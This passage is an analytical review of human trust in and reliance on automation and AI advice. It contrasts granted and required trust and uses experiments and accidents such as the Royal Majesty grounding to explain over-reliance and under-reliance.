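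The equation describes changes in trust better than levels of trust. At perfect performance with no faults, it settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. It also implies that trust recovers fully once a fault is gone, but Lee and Moray's participants did not fully regain their trust when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See think this may be because people who have switched to manual control can't see that the automatic controller now works.

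"Performance" in the equation means what the operator and the machine achieve together. The equation therefore predicts more trust when an operator runs the plant well by hand, even if the automation's own performance doesn't justify it. It models the supply of trust but not the demand, because it has no term for how serious a mistake would be or how much work the automation saves.

### Trust minus self-confidence

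In 1994 Lee and Moray added self-confidence. Participants now rated how confident they were in running the plant by hand as well as how much they trusted the automatic controllers. They tended to use a controller when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, and to work by hand in the opposite case. In the form that Raeth and Reising give, the model is:

share of work left to the machine = w₁ × previous share + w₂ × (trust − self-confidence) + w₃ × individual bias + random variation

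The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term matters. Individual bias is how readily a person accepts automation in general. According to Lee and See, a model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators used the automation.

In the difference "trust minus self-confidence", only the first term is granted trust, the supply. Self-confidence is part of required trust, the demand, because it is the operator's belief about q, their own accuracy, in the threshold formula p > q − c/S. Two operators who both rate their trust at 6 will therefore behave differently if one rates their self-confidence at 8 and the other at 4. The difference leaves out the other parts of required trust, the stakes and the effort saved, perhaps because everyone ran the same plant and these varied too little to matter.

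The other terms are harder to classify as supply or demand. Dependence on the previous share may be habit or the trouble of switching, which is neither. Individual bias could make people think better of a machine or accept a worse one. But the equation already contains each person's trust rating, which should include any effect on their opinion, so whatever the bias adds to use beyond that looks more like a lower demand for trust. John Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), links the bias to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which does not settle the question.

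In Lee and Moray's study, operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence were statistically independent, so the operators were reporting two different feelings. Some circumstances may still affect both. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Knowing the streets increased the drivers' self-confidence, which raised the trust they required. It may also have let them see how bad a route was, which would reduce the trust they granted.

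Gao and Lee later turned the difference between trust and self-confidence into a model of learning, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues restate. Trust moves part of the way towards the operator's latest belief about the machine's capability, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards their latest belief about their own. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. If trust moves a fifth of the way each time, an operator with trust of 5 who sees the machine perform at 8 will then have trust of 5.6. An operator who has switched the machine off keeps learning about their own capability but may learn nothing about the machine's, so their trust can stay low long after someone has repaired it.

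### Does danger reduce trust?

Raeth and Reising wanted an aircraft's computer to predict how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over at any moment. They made three changes to apply Lee and Moray's juice plant equations to a simulated three-hour ground attack by a single-seat fighter. The fighter's decision aid failed twice around the target.

Raeth and Reising stretched the four fault codes into a continuous scale from no error to complete failure. They also replaced the previous trial with a weighted average of several past readings. An experienced pilot's memory fades gradually in this model, while an inexperienced pilot reacts mostly to what has just happened. Lee and Moray's data did not support a longer memory, since going back more than one trial had not improved their predictions. Raeth and Reising added it because they thought it was necessary to represent danger and different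 kinds of pilot.

The third change was danger, which Raeth and Reising define as 100 times the probability that a hazardous event occurs times the probability that such an event causes injury or death. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, danger is 45.

In their model, danger makes pilots trust the machine less but use it more. It limits how far trust can recover, and it also reduces the pilot's self-confidence, which the model sets at 100 minus danger. If an aid has never made an error and the aircraft is performing perfectly, raising danger from 20 to 90 lowers the highest possible trust from about 97% to 85%, and self-confidence from 80% to 10%. If trust is at its limit both times, the difference between trust and self-confidence grows from about 17 points to 75, so the pilot hands over much more work.

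The simulation predicted, for example, that an experienced pilot would leave 29% of the work to the automation during the first failure and 14% during the second, compared with 41% and 34% for an inexperienced pilot. No pilots took part, so these figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence for them. John Lee also pointed out that the original equation came from six-minute intervals, whereas the simulated mission advanced in twelve-second steps.

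Danger mostly affects the demand for trust, but the model's limit on trust treats it as a constraint on supply. Danger in this model comes from outside the aircraft and need not make the decision aid less accurate. A pilot could therefore have the same opinion of the aid over the target as over the home airfield, but want more certainty before following it over the target. Raeth and Reising based the limit partly on Victor Riley's conclusion that people may rely less on automation when errors could have worse consequences and the automation has proved unreliable. But Riley's conclusion is about reliance, which falls when people require more trust as well as when they grant less.

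Raeth and Reising mention another of Riley's results that fits the demand side better. In one experiment, danger had no effect on trust until the automation had failed twice. If danger simply reduced trust, it should have done so from the beginning. Suppose instead that trust starts at 9 and that danger raises the required level from 5 to 7. At first the operator uses the machine in both safe and dangerous conditions, because 9 is enough for either. Once two failures have lowered trust to 6, the operator uses it only in safe conditions. This would explain the result if Riley inferred trust from what people did, but not if their own ratings of trust fell.

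Danger affects the supply of trust when it makes the aid less reliable. Enemy jamming might corrupt the aid's data, for instance, or an emergency might call for manoeuvres that its designers never considered. A well-informed pilot will then trust the aid less. To tell whether danger has changed supply or demand, researchers could ask pilots how likely the aid is to be right in safe conditions and in dangerous ones. If the answers are the same but pilots rely on the aid less in danger, their demand for trust has risen.

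Moray commented that the danger people perceive is what matters. He noted that many climbing accidents happen on the way down, when climbers feel that the worst is over. A pilot on the way home might similarly relax too early and require too little of the aid.

The link between danger and self-confidence is rightly on the demand side, but it is crude. Raeth and Reising themselves mention a Hollywood stunt performer who said he felt calm only during dangerous stunts. Workload also tends to peak along with danger. Raeth and Reising estimate that a pilot flying the whole mission of the two-seat F-15E alone would reach a workload of 160%. Such a pilot would need help and have to hand over some of the work, however confident they were.

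### Understanding a reliable machine

Among operators who use the same automation every day, trust may vary for different reasons than among students who are new to it. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 railway signallers in Britain, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late, but it doesn't indicate what it will do next. A signaller who expects a bad decision can set the route before ARS does or block ARS from part of the track.

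Balfe and colleagues made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, noting every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Although their work was nearly identical, signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, and between 4% and 66% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading. Afterwards the signallers answered a questionnaire with 19 statements about ARS. The researchers then compared those who had intervened most on each workstation with those who had intervened least.

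The operators who intervened least trusted ARS more. They were also more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and that it showed them what it was going to do. But they did not rate it as more competent. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical work, understanding may matter more to trust than competence or reliability, and that this trust may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory.

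There may be a simpler explanation. In the laboratory, experimenters changed how well the machine worked, so competence could affect trust. The signallers were all judging the same system, and they largely agreed about its competence. All of them said it performed well in normal conditions, and they strongly denied that it performed well during disruption. Such similar judgments can't explain why some signallers intervened more than others. Their understanding of the system varied more, perhaps because each had worked out for themselves how it behaved. Their trust may still have depended on competence, as the students' did.

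The result is also statistically fragile. The comparison of high and low intervention involved only 13 people. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity (intervening, monitoring and time away from signalling), there were 57 possible comparisons. Nine were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. The pattern is probably not all noise, but any single difference could be. The direction of influence is also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may need to correct it less, or those who leave it alone may have more opportunity to learn how it behaves.

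Most signallers considered ARS less competent than themselves, yet only one chose not to use it during the observations. The threshold formula explains this because it includes the effort saved as well as the machine's ability compared with the operator's. ARS sets most of the routes, and a signaller can accept somewhat worse decisions on ordinary trains to avoid setting every route by hand. During disruption, when bad decisions matter more, the same signaller may take over.

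### Learning from an AI's advice

Operators of the pasteurisation plants could watch their machines, but people who take advice from an AI often see only its answer and, later, whether it was right. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings with an AI's advice. Over three sessions and 30 rounds, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. They were also told how accurate they and the AI had been.

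People relied more on the AI as they gained experience, and their accuracy improved. Their first estimates, made before seeing the advice, also moved closer to the AI's. But they still gave their own first estimate too much weight and usually settled on an answer between it and the AI's. They did this slightly more when the adviser was human, so a special distrust of machines can't explain it.

Greater reliance could mean that participants had come to trust the AI more or themselves less. The feedback covered both the AI and the participants, and a revised estimate reflects only how much a participant trusts one relative to the other. Participants who have learned to think like the AI also make first estimates closer to its own, so they have less to revise. They may therefore look less reliant on the AI while agreeing with it more.

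In one variation, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when this score was close to its recommendation, and tended to go back to their own judgement when the two conflicted. The old score is evidence about whether this particular recommendation is right, though it doesn't change how good the AI is in general. The trust people grant can therefore change from one piece of advice to the next, even if the adviser's overall reputation stays the same.

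### When the alternatives look worse

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose that people who distrust other people show "deferred trust", transferring their trust to AI, which they see as more neutral or competent. The study asked 55 undergraduates in Colombia whom they would turn to in 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. They could choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Adults received 35% of the choices and AI 28%. For factual questions, the students chose AI more than any other option.

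The researchers then examined three situations in which most students preferred AI. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. But the predictions were weak, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Even a strong link would not show that distrust of humans creates trust in AI. Suppose a student would rate an adult's advice 7 out of 10 and a chatbot's 6, and so asks the adult. If they lose faith in adults and lower that rating to 5, they will ask the chatbot, although its rating is still 6. To show that distrust of humans raises granted trust, researchers would have to find that the chatbot's own rating rises. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas did ask students how much they trusted AI, but their argument relies on which adviser the students chose.

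Some definitions of trust don't make this distinction. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, counts a user's dependence on automation, compared with other ways of doing the task, as an attribute of trust. By that definition, removing the alternatives can raise trust without changing anyone's opinion of the machine. It seems better to treat a lasting low opinion of the alternatives as lowering required trust, and having nobody else to ask at the moment as need for help.

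A lack of alternatives could still raise granted trust. Lee and See note that people usually have to rely on automation before their trust in it can grow, because they learn what it can do by using it. A student who turns to a chatbot only because they distrust everyone else may discover that its answers are good. If a trustworthy adult then came along, the student might keep using the chatbot because their trust in it had grown, or out of habit. Asking students to rate their trust in the chatbot before and after they use it would help distinguish these explanations.

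## How do mismatches lead to over-reliance and under-reliance?

An operator who is free to choose relies on a machine when they trust it at least as much as they think the situation requires. They should rely on it when it deserves at least as much trust as the situation actually requires. Over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore each result from misjudging the machine or misjudging the situation.

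An operator who misjudges the situation misjudges how much trust it requires. For example, an air traffic controller may overlook a second aircraft that makes a bad route dangerous, or overrate their own skill at planning routes. Overrating their own skill counts as misjudging the situation because the trust required depends partly on how well the operator would do alone.

The table gives five examples. Trust of 0.80 here means expecting the machine to be right 80% of the time.

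| Example | Granted trust | Warranted trust | Perceived requirement | True requirement | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine overrated | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Relies | Over-reliance |
| Machine underrated | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Does not rely | Under-reliance |
| Harmless overtrust | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Relies | Right choice |
| Requirement underrated | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Relies | Over-reliance |
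| Requirement overrated | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Does not rely | Under-reliance |

In the last two examples the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated, and they still make the wrong choice.

Overtrust causes a mistake when the requirement falls between warranted and granted trust. If the next route requires 0.90, a controller whose trust is 0.95 will still rely on software that warrants only 0.85. If requirements were spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.00, this much overtrust would cause a mistake in one decision out of five. A controller with calibrated trust who knows the requirement will choose correctly every time, because warranted and granted trust are equal.

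The loss from a wrong choice depends on the gap between warranted trust and the true requirement, multiplied by the stakes. If the stakes are 20 and a mistake does the same harm whether a person or the machine makes it, overrating the machine in the table leads to an average loss of 2 per decision, and underrating the requirement leads to a loss of 1. Once the operator has decided to rely on the machine, the size of their error about it doesn't affect the loss, so trust of 0.81 would have led to the same loss as trust of 0.90.

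Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a controller gives a trust level of 0.90 to software that warrants 0.70, but thinks a route requires 0.95 when 0.80 would be enough. The controller plans the route by hand, which is the right choice. If a briefing corrected only the controller's estimate of the required trust, they would use the software and over-rely on it.

### What the standard account leaves out

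Parasuraman and Riley's terms, misuse and disuse, describe use, not trust, so they cover all four failures in the table. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) judge misuse and disuse against the choices of a rational person, who would rely on an aid when doing so brings the most gain or the least loss.

Lee and See plot trust against the machine's capability. In their diagram, overtrust leads to misuse, distrust leads to disuse, and trust that matches capability leads to appropriate use. By this diagram, the harmless overtrust in the table would lead to misuse, and both operators who misjudged the requirement would use the machine appropriately.

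In the rest of their review, Lee and See go beyond the diagram by treating workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on as separate influences on reliance. They add that biases in self-confidence can have a large effect on whether people rely on a machine appropriately. So the standard account already includes, as part of the context, the possibility that people with calibrated trust can make bad decisions.

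Required trust puts these influences on the same scale as trust. It also separates the operator's beliefs about the situation from the facts, just as calibration separates granted from warranted trust. But working out the true requirement may be harder than counting a machine's errors, because it involves the operator's own accuracy, the value of their effort and the harm a mistake would do.

Lee and See describe two other ways trust can be poorly matched to a machine. One is poor resolution, where large differences in capability make only a small difference to trust. Suppose three programs warrant trust of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, but a controller gives them 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78. The controller will use all three for a task that requires 0.70, even though the first isn't good enough, and will reject all three for a task that requires 0.80, even though the third is more than good enough.

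Trust can also be mismatched to a machine's capability because it lacks specificity. Trust has functional specificity if it distinguishes between a machine's functions or modes, and temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. If a controller trusts route software at 0.85 for every task, that level may be right on average, but it is too low for shortcuts, which warrant 0.95, and too high for climbs, which warrant 0.70.

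A person's sense of the requirement can be just as coarse. A controller who wants 0.80 for every route will over-rely on some routes that need 0.90 and under-rely on some that need only 0.60. Lee and See advise designers to show operators how circumstances affect what the machine can do. Operators also need to know how circumstances affect the harm a mistake would cause, since that harm may change while the machine's accuracy stays the same.

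### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

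About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed two small codes on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot had a much louder alarm for bad position data, but this alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, which used the same speed and heading data. The two positions agreed, so the alarm never sounded. The NTSB says the crew did not notice the problem for more than 34 hours, whereas Lee and See say 24.

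There is good evidence that the officers misjudged the machine. The navigation system had been reliable for three and a half years, and earlier GPS failures had usually set off the alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have stopped thinking they needed an independent source of position. They had one in Loran-C, a radio navigation system, which showed the correct position where the ship ran aground. Two officers said they had occasionally compared it with the GPS, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been cross-checking deliberately. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart was bound to match it.

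The evidence that they misjudged the situation is weaker. A wrong position does little harm in the open ocean, but the shoals off Nantucket are among the most dangerous waters on the US coast. As the ship approached them, the chief officer saw an object on the radar and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, without confirming it by sight. The second officer, who took over the watch, never found the next buoy. Lookouts told him about high red lights, which ships in the lanes can't normally see, and later about blue and white water straight ahead, but he did nothing. The NTSB concluded that neither officer had shown the heightened awareness that an approach to land calls for.

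Checking would also have taken them very little time. If a look at the Loran-C takes $5 worth of an officer's time and reliably prevents a $7 million grounding, skipping it makes sense only if the chance of such a grounding is below about one in 1.4 million.

But officers who are virtually certain of their position have enough trust for dangerous waters too, so their lack of extra care doesn't show that they underrated the danger. The chief officer said that the GPS and radar displays had made it seem unnecessary to confirm the buoy. The second officer said he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. Both explanations suggest too much trust in the machine.

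The second officer had also told the ship's master that he had seen the missing buoy, which suggests he knew the master wanted better evidence than the GPS alone. He may have misjudged the requirement, thinking the master was asking for too much, or he may have wanted to avoid trouble. It is unclear from the NTSB's account which explanation is right.

Part of the accident had little to do with how much the crew trusted the machine or how much trust the task required. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. Set to 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Failing to notice two small codes on a screen also need not be a decision to trust the machine. The autopilot's manual warned that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

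### The Airbus crash

Lee and See also write that pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take control as it crashed their Airbus A320. They give no date or place, so the example is hard to check. They may mean a crash at Toulouse on 30 June 1994, but this is only a guess, because that aircraft was an A330 and an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992.

*The A330 Flight-Test Accident in Toulouse*, a short account from the German research group RVS, says the crew were testing the autopilot during a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. The aircraft rolled sharply, and Airbus's chief test pilot didn't recover it in time. Aviation Week's *Earlier Control Takeover Might Have Averted A330 Crash* is part of a translation of the French investigators' preliminary report.

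If this is the crash Lee and See had in mind, the pilot probably left the autopilot in control for too long. He may have expected it to recover, and so trusted it too much. Or he may have overestimated how much time he would have to correct a mistake so close to the ground, and so required too little trust before relying on it. He may also have held back because the purpose of the flight was to see what the autopilot would do. RVS notes that there were also questions about whether the cockpit's design had helped or hindered the pilots. None of this shows whether a misjudgment was to blame, or which kind.

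### The paper mills

The third example, of under-reliance, comes from Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces that were introducing computers in the 1980s. She described paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See quote an operator from her book who used to judge how a boiler was running from its sounds and the colour of its fire. Other workers had told him they went by smell. He felt uncomfortable "being away from these sights and smells".

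His discomfort might have been a lack of trust in the new equipment, since he could no longer see for himself what was going on. Zuboff's other findings give this reading some support. Operators with previous experience of computer systems trusted and accepted the automation more. Trust grew first from trial and error, then from understanding how the technology worked, and finally from faith.

But the operator's remark is also about his own skill. Someone who can tell from the colour of a flame how to adjust a boiler has good reason to require a lot from a machine that would replace them. They can't use this skill in a control room away from the boiler, so they should require less of the machine there. Operators who still judged themselves by what they could do beside the boiler would require too much of it.

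Experience with computers doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it could make people think better of the machine or teach them how well they can work without the old sights and smells. To call the rejection under-reliance, we also need to know that the controllers would have done better than the operators, and Lee and See mention only the "potential benefits" that the mills lost.

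### When the operator has no choice

Operators sometimes rely on a machine even though they trust it less than they think reliance requires. Suppose an employer tells controllers to accept the software's routes unless they can prove a conflict exists. A controller whose trust in the software is 0.70, but who thinks relying on it requires 0.80, will follow it anyway. If the software warrants 0.70 and the requirement is 0.80, the controller has judged both correctly but is still over-relying. More training would not help, because the employer's rule causes the over-reliance. If the software warranted 0.90, the same rule would prevent the controller from under-relying.

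The need for help is different because it can change which choice is best. Suppose the controller normally gets 80% of routes right, but only 50% at peak traffic. Software that is right 70% of the time may fall short of the ordinary requirement and still be a much better choice during the peak. An observer who applied the ordinary requirement would mistake its use then for over-reliance. The employer may still be to blame for leaving one controller with so much traffic.

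Lack of choice can also stop people relying on a machine. An employer may forbid its use, or there may be no time to switch it on. The rule for when operators rely on a machine is therefore useful only when they have a choice. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had one, because the sea was calm and the cruise line had told them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, though it hadn't told them to compare the GPS with the Loran-C.

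Researchers can find out whether operators rely on a machine because they have to by asking what they would do if free to choose. A controller who would plan the route by hand is relying on the software because of the rule or the workload, however much they trust it.

### Why people misjudge

Dzindolet and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, attribute misuse and disuse to how people think, how they compare themselves with the machine, and how much effort they are willing to make.

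The first explanation is automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence. In 1995, for example, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, chose the first radio beacon on their computer's list. It was the beacon for Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and soon hit a mountain. People who take such shortcuts may never consider how much trust the decision requires.

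Dzindolet and colleagues looked for automation bias by showing people about 200 photographs of countryside for three-quarters of a second each. About half contained a camouflaged soldier. Before answering, participants saw the answer of an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They made errors 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers took this to mean that misuse was more common than disuse.

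This comparison is an unfair test of misuse. Someone who always follows an aid that is 90% accurate will be right or wrong exactly when the aid is. By the researchers' measure, this person would be misusing the aid as badly as possible. But if they would be right only 70% of the time on their own, always following the aid is a very good choice.

The second explanation, relative trust, comes close to a comparison of supply and demand. People compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and both estimates can be biased. They tend to overrate their own ability, which raises the trust they require, and to expect too much of machines they haven't used. In one study, participants expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human helper to make about 46. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that making an aid more reliable won't increase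 its use until people think it is better than they are. Their conclusion leaves out the effort an aid saves, which can make it worth using even if it is slightly worse than the person.

Relative trust doesn't explain all of their results. In one set of experiments, participants saw the aid's verdict only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, in cafeteria coupons worth 50 cents for each right answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. Neither choice required extra work, because all the answers had already been given.

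Some participants may not have believed the figures, and about a quarter of those in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Others thought it was fairer to earn a reward through their own work. About 17% of participants with an automated aid gave this kind of reason, compared with 44% of those with a human helper. For someone who cares about earning the reward, turning down a better aid may not be a mistake.

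The third explanation is motivation. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks make it harder to do the work oneself, so people rely on the machine more. In one flight simulation, participants over-relied on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to do by hand. High rewards or penalties should make people work harder and rely on the machine less. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore expect disuse to be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, and mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had switched off their automated systems.

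But they also predict that higher rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the coupon experiments, which seems to contradict this. Both effects are possible. High stakes may lead people to compare themselves with the machine more carefully and accept a better aid, or to do the job themselves even if the machine would do it better. In the second case, people act as if the stakes had raised the requirement more than they have. The coupon experiments can't separate these effects because every participant had the same rewards.

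### Can there be a target for trust?

Both too much and too little trust can do harm. Beltrão and colleagues suggest cutoffs for the right amount on their questionnaire, which gives scores from 1 to 5. They call a score of 2.30 or less undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate, and 3.61 or more overtrust.

In surveys by Beltrão and colleagues, people chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust. The researchers merged neighbouring answers until they had four groups whose average scores clearly differed. They then set the limits using the 95% confidence intervals around the average scores of the least and most trusting groups.

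A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know a group's average, not how widely its members' scores vary. In the larger survey, the most trusting group averaged 3.68, just above the overtrust limit of 3.61. If the group's scores followed a bell curve, roughly 45% of its members would fall below that limit and count as having adequate trust. The limits are therefore a poor guide to whether any one person trusts too much.

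More importantly, the limits contain no information about how well the technology works, because they come from surveys of people who had watched a short video about it and judged a hypothetical use. Beltrão and colleagues say they base the limits on Lee and See's idea of resolution, but they describe it as a match between trust and capability, which Lee and See call calibration. Their surveys can't show whether trust matches capability. Beltrão and colleagues do say that the ranges are only a starting point.

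The right amount of trust for a single decision depends on whether the machine warrants as much trust as the decision requires. If the decision requires 0.80 and the machine warrants 0.85, any trust from 0.80 up to complete trust leads to the right choice. If the machine warrants only 0.70, any trust below 0.80 leads to the right choice. So a trust score of 3.7 might be harmless for someone paying for lunch by face scan if the bank refunds mistakes, while 3.0 might be too high for a police officer deciding whether to arrest someone.

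## Do experiments show that required trust affects reliance apart from granted trust?

Many experiments show that trust alone does not determine whether people rely on a machine. It is much less certain that required trust explains the remaining variation, because researchers seldom ask people how much trust they would need. They often vary the danger without measuring trust, or measure trust without recording whether people rely on the machine.

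A better test would keep the machine's performance the same and change something that should affect only the trust required, such as the stakes, the extra harm from a machine's mistake, or the effort needed to check its output. It would also record whether people rely on the machine and, separately, how often they expect it to be right.

Workload is less suitable for this purpose, because its effect on reliance may come from need for help instead of required trust.

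Raising the stakes can also change granted trust. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI advice in a diagnosis task, predicted that people with more at stake would take longer, follow wrong advice less often and trust the AI less, because closer attention would reveal more of its errors. Someone who relies on the AI less after noticing more errors may require as much trust as before.

### Why reliance alone is not enough

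A controller who stops accepting a certain kind of route may trust the software less than before or require more trust. A researcher who infers required trust only from what people do can therefore explain any result afterward, but can't predict which result will occur. If controllers accept fewer routes in dangerous traffic, the researcher can say that the danger raised the trust they required. If they accept more, the researcher can say that they feared their own mistakes more than the software's, so the danger lowered it.

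One solution is to vary the machine's accuracy as well as the danger, tell people how accurate it is, and find the accuracy at which they start relying on it. If they started at 70% when the stakes were low and at 79% when the stakes were high, the difference would be a rise in required trust, because they had been told the machine's accuracy. But this would work only if people took the figures seriously. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experimental economics, cites work by Diecidue and colleagues in which people did not distinguish well enough between different probabilities that a machine's prediction was right.

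Irlenbusch also points out that economists rarely observe trust directly. They usually study behaviour such as taking advice or delegating a decision, and what this reveals about trust depends on the incentives and information people had.

A questionnaire helps only if people's answers are about the machine. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), an experiment on military convoys, used a trust scale that included the statement "I am wary of the system". As with Beltrão and colleagues' questionnaire, people who were worried about the consequences could seem to have a lower opinion of the machine. Asking people how many of the system's next 20 recommendations they expect to be right would be safer.

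When trust is measured also matters, because a person who has just followed a machine may report more trust in it to justify the choice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design that avoids this. People report their trust after each problem, and the researchers check whether it predicts what each person does on the next one.

### How closely does reliance follow trust?

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations from earlier studies between people's trust in a machine and how much they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, which means trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but these extremes came from experiments with 18 and 6 people respectively.

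Differences in required trust would weaken the correlation between granted trust and reliance, because a cautious person may trust a machine more than a bold person does and still use it less. But the differences would have to be very large to explain a correlation as low as 0.15. Suppose that half of the people rely on the machine, that granted and required trust both follow bell curves, and that the two are unrelated. If required trust varies as much as granted trust, the correlation should be about 0.56. To bring it down to 0.15, required trust would have to vary about five times as much as granted trust. Crude questionnaires, habit and need for help probably account for much of the gap between 0.56 and 0.15. Also, people who have all used the same machine may trust it to a similar degree.

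*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link in an experiment with 17 US Army aviators. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could switch on automation for any task at any time. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

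Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this automation after each trial predicted how long they left it on. More surprisingly, the automation's reliability did not affect that time either. The aviators may not have noticed differences in reliability in such short trials, or they may have noticed but required so little trust that 70% reliability was enough. The second explanation illustrates the identification problem, because the experiment did not measure how much trust they required.

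The experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship, because with only 17 people a simple correlation has to be about 0.48 to be statistically significant, which is three times Patton's average. The questionnaire also measured trust in the automation as a whole, but the aviators chose to automate resource management in 87% of trials and tracking in 75%, compared with only 37% for communications and 35% for system monitoring. They may have trusted some functions more than others, or found some jobs more tiresome to do by hand.

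Trust can also change without a matching change in reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that people who reported less trust did not always rely on the AI correspondingly less. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, for example, after people saw an AI make mistakes, their trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. A threshold would produce this result if many people still had more trust than they required, but habit would produce it too. If a person requires trust of 0.80, a fall from 0.90 to 0.82 would not change their reliance.

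### Workload and time pressure

A prompt to switch on the automation appeared whenever the Army aviators' performance dropped too low. They were more likely to follow it when they felt busier, but their trust didn't predict whether they followed it. They rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. This is consistent with need for help affecting reliance separately from trust.

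However, the aviators rated their own workload, which Ranes and colleagues had not set independently. An aviator who was struggling for another reason might have felt busier and also been readier to accept help. The researchers did vary the order of easy and hard periods, which had no effect on use, but the two orders had similar average difficulty (6.0 and 7.2 on a scale where the hardest periods scored 9).

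Pearson and colleagues found an apparently opposite result when they asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a convoy through a hostile city. A computer map showing past bomb attacks favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. One possible reason is that checking whether a tool deserves trust takes effort, and busy people have less attention to spare for it.

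The two findings are compatible because workload was associated with the aviators' behavior but with the students' feelings. A busy operator may trust a machine less and use it more. Neither experiment found both effects in the same people, and the students' workload scores were unreliable because their answers to the different workload questions agreed poorly.

Patton varied task difficulty directly. In the first of three experiments, 155 students ran a simulated warehouse, matching package codes on one side of the screen and dispatching trucks on the other. They could use an automated alert that told them when a truck was full and was right about 86% of the time. Patton made the task harder by using package codes that looked alike, such as OQPC and OQCU.

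The harder codes reduced accuracy from 93% to 81% for packages and from 63% to 57% for trucks. According to the threshold formula, people who do worse alone should accept a worse machine, so more of them should have switched on the alert. But 60% chose it at one level of difficulty and 55% at the other, which is not a significant difference. The students' confidence in doing the truck task by hand also hardly changed, from 6.55 to 6.33 out of 10. If the trust people require depends on how well they *think* they would do alone, they had little reason to require less for the harder task.

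Self-confidence did distinguish the students who used the alert from those who did not. Each student chose twice whether to have it on. Those who never did trusted it less than the others, but those who used it once and those who used it both times trusted it about equally. Self-confidence was highest in students who never used the alert, lower in those who used it once, and lowest in those who used it both times. This is some of the better evidence that a part of required trust affects reliance separately from granted trust, and it agrees with Lee and Moray's work on the juice plant. But Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after the students had made their choices, to avoid influencing them, so recent practice without the alert could have raised the confidence of those who chose not to use it.

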